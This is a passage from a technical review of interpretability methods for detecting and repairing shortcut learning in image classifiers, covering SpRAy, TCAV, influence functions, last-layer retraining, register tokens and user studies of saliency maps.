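A single map shows little, since the cue may be missing from that image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore begin by making a map for every image of a class. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a saliency method that starts with the class score and passes it backward through the network. If neuron $j$ holds relevance $R_j$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation, then neuron $i$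 receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

The next step is to group similar maps, which Lapuschkin and colleagues do with a method they call Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. The software shrinks the maps to a common small size and computes how similar they are. One common measure for maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

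$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Spectral clustering then looks for sets of maps with strong similarities inside the set and weak ones to everything else. It does this through the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities, and a large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are. Because SpRAy compares maps and not photographs, it can put two very different pictures of horses together if both maps are bright in the same corner. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a 2019 follow-up, plots the results on a plane so that a person can also look for groups by eye.

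Someone then looks at a few examples from each group and guesses which cue the model is using. To test the guess, they remove the cue from images that have it, add it to images that don't, and run the model again. If removing a watermark changes the model's answer, the model was using the watermark, whether or not the saliency method is faithful in general.

### A horse classifier that read a copyright tag

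Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The first, an older type based on Fisher vectors, summarised local patterns of edges and fed the summary to a linear classifier. The second was a deep network, pretrained elsewhere and fine-tuned on PASCAL photographs. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a score for ranking true horse photographs above the rest) of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively.

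The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were brightest in the bottom left corner, where many of the photographs had a copyright tag. The researchers found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images in the collection. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse, but the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier's answer changed to "horse".

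SpRAy sorted the older classifier's maps for horse photographs into four groups. One group highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

The grouping also revealed a fault in the deep network. That network accepts only square images, so the software had filled out each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue band, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

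In the horse case, researchers used the maps to identify the tags as a possible cue and edited photographs to confirm that the classifier relied on them. The standard test didn't reveal the problem because its photographs had the tags too, and according to Lapuschkin and colleagues the artefact had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Testing on horse photographs from another source would probably have shown that something was wrong, but not that the tags were the cause.

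Some cues outside the object are less clearly mistakes. The older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water is a reasonable clue to a boat in most photographs, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on where people plan to use the classifier.

SpRAy performed much worse when Delzer and Bender retested it in 2026. They used collections of 1,000 images in which only ten images of a class went against the planted pattern, and tried to identify which images had the cue. When the cue was the brightness of a plain background, SpRAy grouped the images almost perfectly. With the watermarked faces, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the rare group with bold watermarks, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, it produced no usable groups.

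Automatic clustering almost never worked in these experiments, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on plots, after trying many layers and settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same. Their test was harder than the horse case, where a fifth of the images had the tag. SpRAy also grouped some tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture, and some faces by background colour. These unplanned patterns happened to correlate with the labels, so SpRAy may be better at finding possible cues than at identifying every image that contains a cue chosen in advance.

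### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

In the best-known medical case, researchers discovered the wrong cue mainly by testing on outside data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test images.

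A network trained on images from those two hospitals together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks did significantly worse on outside images in three of five comparisons. In the other two, networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on Indiana's images as on their own hospital's.

A drop like this could have other causes, such as a different mix of patients, so Zech and colleagues ran two more experiments. They first trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The X-rays therefore contain more than enough information for a pneumonia classifier to distinguish the hospitals. They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was the same at both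 hospitals, the classifier did about equally well on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the classifier improved on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the classifier was using the hospital as a clue, because the training sets differed in little except how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

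Zech and colleagues also made coarse saliency maps, of 7 by 7 cells, for 100 NIH images to see which regions identified the hospital. They used examples to illustrate the influence of features such as the laterality label, which marks the patient's left or right side. These maps were for the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. Later accounts, including Delzer and Bender's, describe a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. The maps made that mechanism plausible, but the evidence that diagnosis depended on the hospital came from the outside data and the altered pneumonia rates.

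Cues can also vary within one hospital. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) concerns view position, or whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. A classifier trained to ignore view position did better than a standard one on images from an outside hospital. Anyone who works with X-rays knows about view position, so no map was needed to suspect it.

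### Shortcuts in text

Text datasets contain shortcuts called annotation artefacts, which come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples. For instance, if people writing false statements tend to use the word "not", a classifier can learn to look for that word and ignore the meaning. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example from Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), who used influence functions to rank training examples by their effect on a text classifier's predictions. The rankings revealed that the model depended on artefacts in its dataset, and gradient-based saliency maps pointed to similar conclusions. Bastings and colleagues later planted shortcuts in text and found that no saliency method was reliable everywhere, because success varied with the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

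Adebayo and colleagues also list *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, among the successes for explanation methods. But Adebayo and colleagues point out that in many of these successes, including Han's, the researchers already knew or suspected what the shortcut was.

### Testing a concept that the user names

Some cues have no fixed place in the image, so a saliency map can't locate them. For example, a colour cast covers the whole image, and a patient's sex shows in many small details. For such cues, a user can try TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018.

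The user supplies images with and without the concept, such as hospital tags, and the software trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer $l$. The classifier's weights form a vector $v_C$, which serves as the concept's direction. For an image $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$, the sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

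where $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the score for class $k$. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the value is positive.

A direction can separate two sets of images by chance, so the software repeats the procedure many times and applies a significance test. If most of the images with tags also show sick patients, the direction will represent sickness as well as tags, so Delzer and Bender recommend taking both sets from the same class.

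TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody thinks of. ACE, a related method, is designed to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping them. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it on images with a planted hospital tag, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples. The segmentation was also ineffective for stripes and blurring.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

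The case reports leave out the times when someone looked at the maps and missed a shortcut. Researchers estimate how often that happens by planting a shortcut and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared maps from 15 saliency methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08. Against a more forgiving standard, which weighted the ideal map by each method's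 own map of the empty background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The maps responded to the backgrounds, but how well they did so depends a lot on the standard.

The experiment also tested whether people could use the maps. Fifty-four participants acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients from noisy copies of the image) and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but they did not firmly reject the model. They gave lower ratings overall to a model trained with wrong labels, with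 medians of 1, 2 and 1, and they judged that model overwhelmingly by its predictions.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In the 2020 experiment, the maps came from images that contained the misleading backgrounds. An engineer who receives a finished model may have no such images, or may not know which part of them is misleading. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around that situation.

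The researchers used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class only. To test whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then measured how often the model switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as faulty if it switched on more than 85% of these images, and as sound if it switched on fewer than 10% for every cue.

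They tested four saliency methods, TCAV and influence functions. For saliency maps, they made three comparisons with the same measure of visual similarity as in 2020:

- *Known cue:* the faulty model's map for an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- *Cause for concern:* the faulty model's map for an image without the cue, compared with a sound model's map for the same image. A high score is bad, because the user would see nothing unusual.
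- *False alarm:* the two models' maps for an image with the cue. A high score is bad, because the user might blame a sound model.

On hand X-rays where the known cue was a tag, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. When the cue was a blurred background, no method scored above 0.21. Knowing the cue therefore helps only if a saliency map can display it.

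More worryingly, the sound models' maps for images with a tag also resembled the ideal map of the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, although these models ignored the tag. Saliency methods tend to highlight high-contrast objects such as tags even when the model ignores them, so a bright patch over a tag is not enough to show that the model relies on it.

For images without the tag, the maps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. The score of 0.75 supports that conclusion, but the lower scores are hard to interpret. By their rule of thumb, a score below 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps from those methods did differ. But two sound networks trained from different random weights would also give somewhat different maps, and a user with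 only one model has no second set of maps for comparison.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV gave similar results for the faulty and sound models. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps. Influence functions ranked training images with the cue near the top if the test image also had the cue, so the user had to choose a test image that contained it.

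In a second user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups that the models might rely on misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings for a faulty model.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
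| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made uninformed participants a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only informed participants using TCAV rejected it, and TCAV tested for the specific problem they had been warned about.

### Information that people cannot see

These results might mean that the explanations contain no sign of an unknown cue, or that they contain one people can't recognise. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue for the second possibility. They also criticise the similarity measures. In one of their checks, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where an ideal explanation scored 1.

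They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty image models and 100 sound ones. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether a single explanation came from a faulty model. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, for images it had not seen, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

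The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise. On dSprites, a set of flat shapes, Integrated Gradients maps scored 0.72 to 0.83, and a method that ranks influential training examples scored 0.80 to 0.89. On 3dshapes, a set of coloured three-dimensional scenes, the maps scored 0.99 to 1.00. They scored almost as high on 3dshapes images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have let a person identify the faulty models.

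The experiment shows that learning a shortcut changes a model's explanations even where the shortcut is absent, but it doesn't yet give engineers a way to find shortcuts. The classifier learned from 70 faulty models that all had the same planted cue, so whoever built it had to know the cue. A practical detector would have to recognise shortcuts that weren't in its training set, on photographs or X-rays, and with one model to examine instead of 200. The result is a good reason to try building such a detector, and it doesn't contradict the finding that people miss unknown cues.

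### What to do first, and what it costs

If someone suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, the most reliable approach is to test the cue directly. To decide which of their models were faulty, Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to images and counted how many answers changed. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations or gradients, so it can be used just as easily on vision transformers and vision-language models as on the convolutional networks in the planted-cue studies of photographs and X-rays.

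When the cue is hard to add or remove, as with gender or the hospital where an image was taken, the simple baseline is accuracy by subgroup. Someone labels a sample of images for the cue and computes accuracy for each combination of class and cue. Delzer and Bender's figures below show how much this can reveal. In each task, the cue matched the class in 98% of the training and validation images.

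| Task and planted cue | Overall accuracy, validation images | Average of the four subgroups, test images | Worst subgroup, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling; watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

Most of the effort goes into the labels. With 100 images in a subgroup, the standard error of the accuracy is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to detect differences like these. But the rare subgroups are the ones that matter, and Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images in each rare subgroup, so the measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%. A developer with so few images has to find or make more.

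Explanation methods also take this kind of work. For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept, had a radiologist mark the regions of the hand, and trained the linear classifier 100 times. If the concept is a suspected shortcut, the same labelled images would mostly suffice for a subgroup check, which measures the harm directly. SpRAy needs no labels for the cue, but it needs a map for every image and someone to examine the groups patiently.

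That effort is easiest to justify when nobody suspects a problem yet. Even then, it makes sense to test the model on data from another source first, because a drop in accuracy like the one at Indiana can be detected without any theory about its cause. Grouped maps can then suggest what to test, though they are more likely to reveal a copyright tag than a blurred background. Finding nothing in them is not good evidence that the model is sound.

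## Repairing training data, classifiers and architectures

A developer who knows that a classifier relies on hospital tags can change the training data, the classifier or the network's design. Interpretability deserves credit for the repair if an explanation either showed what to change or was part of the repair, and if a simple baseline would not have worked as well.

### Estimating what one training example did

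The direct way to learn what a training example did is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a set of 20,000 takes 20,000 retrainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function estimates how the loss $L$ (the error that training tries to reduce) on a test example would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

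$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right measures how the loss on $z$ changes with the weights, evaluated at the trained weights $\hat\theta$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives the change in weights, which is smaller in directions where moving the weights would raise the loss on the other examples more. The gradient on the left converts the change in weights into a change in test loss. With $n$ training examples, deleting $z$ changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. Sorting the examples by this number ranks them from most harmful to most helpful.

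Koh and Liang tested influence ranking on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 children from the training data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a child. For one of the misjudged children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Counting the training patients by age would also have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to check age.

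In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang looked for wrong labels by computing each example's influence on itself, $\mathcal{I}(z,z)$, which estimates how badly the model would do on the example if it hadn't been trained on it. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression to detect spam, and simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence. This repaired the data with fewer checks than the simple baseline of starting with the highest-loss emails.

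### Why the estimates failed in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can satisfy both conditions, but deep networks generally satisfy neither. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a convolutional network and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes, but that network had only 2,616 parameters.

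Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the check on larger networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining was 0.87 for a similar small network, 0.51 for one with 44,000 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Retraining itself was part of the problem, because two more rounds of training on all the data changed the loss on one ImageNet test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million.

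Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that most of the mismatch arises because influence estimates and retraining measure different things. Retraining from scratch can produce quite different weights, while an influence estimate describes how the existing model would change if it adjusted to the removal of an example but stayed close to its current weights and predictions. They found that the estimates matched this change well, and argued that it is still useful for finding wrong labels. That is a fair defence of using the estimates to find wrong labels, but they remain unreliable for predicting what a retrained model would do.

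Even finding wrong labels is less dependable on hard images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) examined one misclassified test image from each of two datasets in which some training labels had been flipped. Of the ten most harmful training examples for each image, all had flipped labels for the handwritten digit, but only three did for the chest X-ray.

### What replaced them by 2026

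The most accurate method for predicting the effect of deleting training examples is to differentiate through the whole training run. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) store enough information to reconstruct each training step, then work backward from the test loss to obtain its exact derivative with respect to the weight of every training example. When they deleted random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found similar results for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text in *Bergson*, a software library for this kind of work. Across 400 retrained models, MAGIC scored 0.983 and EK-FAC, a leading approximation to influence functions, scored 0.257.

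For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. It also requires control of the training run, so someone who downloads a finished model can use it only on their own fine-tuning. Its predictions get worse as a larger share of the training data is deleted, because they extrapolate from small changes.

The original method has a different weakness when it is used to find wrong labels. A network that trains long enough memorises them, and their loss and self-influence shrink until they resemble those of correct labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using photographs with human labelling errors. Once the model had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, loss, gradient size and self-influence separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.76. Memorising a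 label shrinks the gradient but doesn't erase its pattern across the weights, so Li and colleagues divide out the size and compare each example's pattern with the average for each class. They then relabel the example as the nearest other class and flag it if the new label fits better. This reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, and retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 points.

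The simple baseline is confident learning, which trains extra models on parts of the data and flags labels that disagree with each model's predictions on data it hasn't seen. Over 11 settings it had an AUC of 0.969, against 0.958 for the gradient test, and cleaning the data with either method helped about as much. Confident learning took 23 minutes, while the gradient test took 14 seconds. A developer who can do a few more training runs therefore doesn't need to look at gradients. The gradient test is more useful to someone who receives a finished model and its data, although it misses many label errors between similar classes.

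Results for language models are mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences that supported a fact or a grammatical pattern, retrained small models, and kept the cases in which the ability disappeared. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly for the original model. For facts, at most 35% of the influence methods' top ten sentences contained the relevant pair of names, and keyword search did worse. But for reflexive pronouns, all of keyword search's top ten sentences contained the pattern, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best on all three tasks, and simple baselines, such as a language model used as a classifier, sometimes matched or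 beat them.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the test example used in standard influence functions with a direction in the activations that stands for a trait such as "evil". They rank fine-tuning examples by their effect on that direction, remove the worst and retrain. This reduced the trait more than standard influence functions did on four datasets that make a model misbehave. A faster version only measures how far each example's activations point in the direction. It took 57 seconds per thousand examples instead of 1,161 and did comparably in many settings, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the direction rather than the influence calculation.

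### Repairing a classifier

Developers often can't clean the data, because the cue appears in nearly every example of a class. The table shows how three repairs to the model performed. Only the studies of last-layer retraining report results for the worst-served group. The other figures are for all images in test sets where the cue no longer predicts the label.

| Repair | Test images | Ordinary model | Repaired model |
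|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on forbidden gradients | Digits with a misleading grey patch | about 60% | about 99% |
| Retrained last layer | Birds, worst pairing of bird type and background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Retrained last layer | Hair colour, worst pairing of hair and gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | Bird species on unfamiliar backgrounds | about 37% | about 52% |

**Penalising gradients.** Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an expert to mark the parts of each input that should not matter. Training then minimises

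$$\sum_n -\log p_{n,y_n} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\|\theta\|^2$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for example $n$, $y_n$ is the correct class, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises sensitivity to forbidden pixels, and the third keeps the weights small. In their digit test, a patch in one corner had a shade that matched the label during training and was random afterwards. The figures in the table come from a later comparison by Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*. They also made the digit's colour the misleading cue, and there the penalty left accuracy near zero, because the same pixels carried both colour and shape.

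This repair uses an explanation, a gradient map, but doesn't depend on it. Someone who can mark the patch can also paint random shades over it in the training images, which removes the cue without any gradients. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee that the model ignores a region, since the score may only have levelled off there. Ross and colleagues propose something more distinctive for cases where nobody has marked anything. They train a series of models, training each to avoid the inputs that earlier ones relied on, and let an expert choose among them.

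**Retraining the last layer.** Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, then freeze every layer except the last. They replace the last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each subgroup, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The large gains in the table mean that the frozen layers already carried enough information about the birds, and that the old last layer gave the background too much weight. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both tasks. Retraining only the last layer did about as well as Group DRO, which retrains the whole network to do well on its worst subgroup and reached 91.4% on the birds and 88.9% on hair colour.

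For this method, the developer needs the same subgroup labels that a subgroup accuracy check uses, but no saliency map or named concept. Interpretability contributed the idea that a simple classifier on frozen activations can reveal what a network has learned, but a developer can apply the method without examining any activations.

**Concept bottlenecks.** *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds the explanation into the classifier. One part of the network predicts human-named concepts, such as wing colour or the narrowing of a knee joint, and a second part predicts the label from those concepts alone. An expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept, and the label updates. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Without corrections, the bottleneck graded knees about as well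 as an ordinary network and was slightly worse at identifying birds on their normal backgrounds.

The explanation is necessary here because an expert can't correct a concept that the model doesn't display. It is less clear that the correction is worth making. A radiologist who can judge the joint space can probably grade the knee too, so correcting concepts should be compared with asking the radiologist for the grade. The bird results also overstate the method's benefit, because Koh and colleagues used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. Correcting several concepts therefore came close to telling the model the species. The approach makes most sense when the concepts are easier to judge than the label and someone can pay for the concept labels.

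### Smaller filters on ImageNet

The value of interpretability is least established in architecture design, where Orgad and colleagues observe that most improvements still come from trial and error. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists several cases where he believes interpretability led to better designs, starting with the network that Zeiler and Fergus built after visualising an earlier ImageNet winner.

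The visualisations suggested using smaller first-layer filters, but other researchers soon began using smaller filters too. In 2014 Simonyan and Zisserman used 3-by-3 filters throughout networks of up to 19 layers. They noted that the best 2013 entries had used smaller first-layer filters, but they chose small filters because stacks of them need fewer weights and allow more depth. Without visualisation, the field would probably have made the same change a few months later.

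### Register tokens

The evidence is stronger for register tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found bright specks on empty background in the attention maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The specks were the roughly 2% of patches whose activations were far larger than the rest. Probes trained on single patches predicted a patch's position less accurately from these outliers than from normal patches (22.8% against 41.7%), but predicted the class of the whole image more accurately (69.0% against 65.8%). The researchers concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

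To fix this, they added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and ignored them in the output. After retraining, the specks disappeared. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but a method that finds objects from the network's internal maps improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one standard dataset. Registers did not improve the accuracy of a supervised transformer, which stayed at 84.7%, and object discovery got slightly worse for a model trained on images with captions.

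Language researchers had already tried extra tokens as memory. The inspection gave researchers a reason to use them in vision and led them to predict correctly what would happen. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues identified the few neurons that produce the outliers and moved their large activations into a blank token while the model ran, which gave much of the benefit without retraining. Meta's DINOv3, also from 2025, kept the trained registers. Of Potts's examples, adding registers is the design change that is easiest to trace to something researchers saw inside a network.

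### Induction heads and state-space models

Potts also credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state-space models. An induction head is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. After "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", for example, it makes "Dursley" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads account for much of a transformer's ability to use patterns in its prompt. State-space models replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts but makes exact recall harder.

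In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned this pattern into a small test. A transformer scored 100%, and two existing state-space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. On a related test, recalling the value paired with a key, the state-space models scored 86.0% and 78.0%. The researchers then designed a layer called H3, in which one component stores recent tokens, another stores information over the whole sequence, and multiplication lets the model compare them. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests, and came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on web text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer's perplexity by a point.

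Research on induction heads gave the designers a target and a quick way to measure progress towards it. But the key-value test came from work on neural memory in 2016, before anyone had described induction heads, and it would have exposed a similar weakness. The path to BASED, Potts's other example, relied even less on looking inside models. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) sorted prediction errors by type, which requires only the models' outputs, and found that recall of earlier text explained 82% of the gap between attention and a family of more efficient models. BASED followed in 2024, combining an efficient approximation to attention with exact attention over nearby words. Research on induction heads made a modest contribution to these designs by helping to explain why recall mattered and suggesting one good test.

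## Helping people judge a model's prediction

A doctor who uses a classifier usually can't retrain or redesign it, but must decide for each patient whether to accept its answer. An explanation should help the doctor accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this in more than a hundred studies with people, counting only those that used images.

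### Liking, predicting and deciding

These studies measure three things, and the easiest to measure is whether people like an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 people saliency maps from classifiers trained in a new way, and the participants judged these maps more sufficient and trustworthy. Other experiments test whether people can predict what the model will do with a new input, since someone who understands a classifier should know roughly when it will fail. The hardest test, and the one that matters to a patient, is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than with the model's answer alone.

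In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 experiments with saliency maps and noted that the maps often increased people's trust in a model without improving their work with it.

An experiment testing whether explanations improve people's decisions needs people working alone, people who see the model's answer, and people who see the answer with an explanation. Without the second condition, an improvement caused by the answer can be wrongly attributed to the explanation. The order of the conditions matters too. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then read them again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but seeing the images a second time may have contributed to the gain.

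Experimenters should also report results separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose the model is right in a share $q$ of cases. If an explanation raises users' accuracy by $g$ on those cases and lowers it by $l$ on the others, overall accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = q\,g - (1-q)\,l$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by 5 points when the model is right but lowers it by 20 points when the model is wrong, their overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points. An explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often can therefore improve their average accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors.

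*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Among studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 found that clinicians understood the explanations, 24 of 33 found greater trust and 23 of 34 found better decisions. Only six tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and two of those found that they did.

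The figure for decisions is too high, because it includes studies that compared explained advice with no advice. One of the 23 is an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's answer and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. Most of the improvement came from the answer, and the extra 0.8 points with the map were not statistically significant. Many of the other studies were very small, with a median of ten clinicians.

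### Predicting an image classifier

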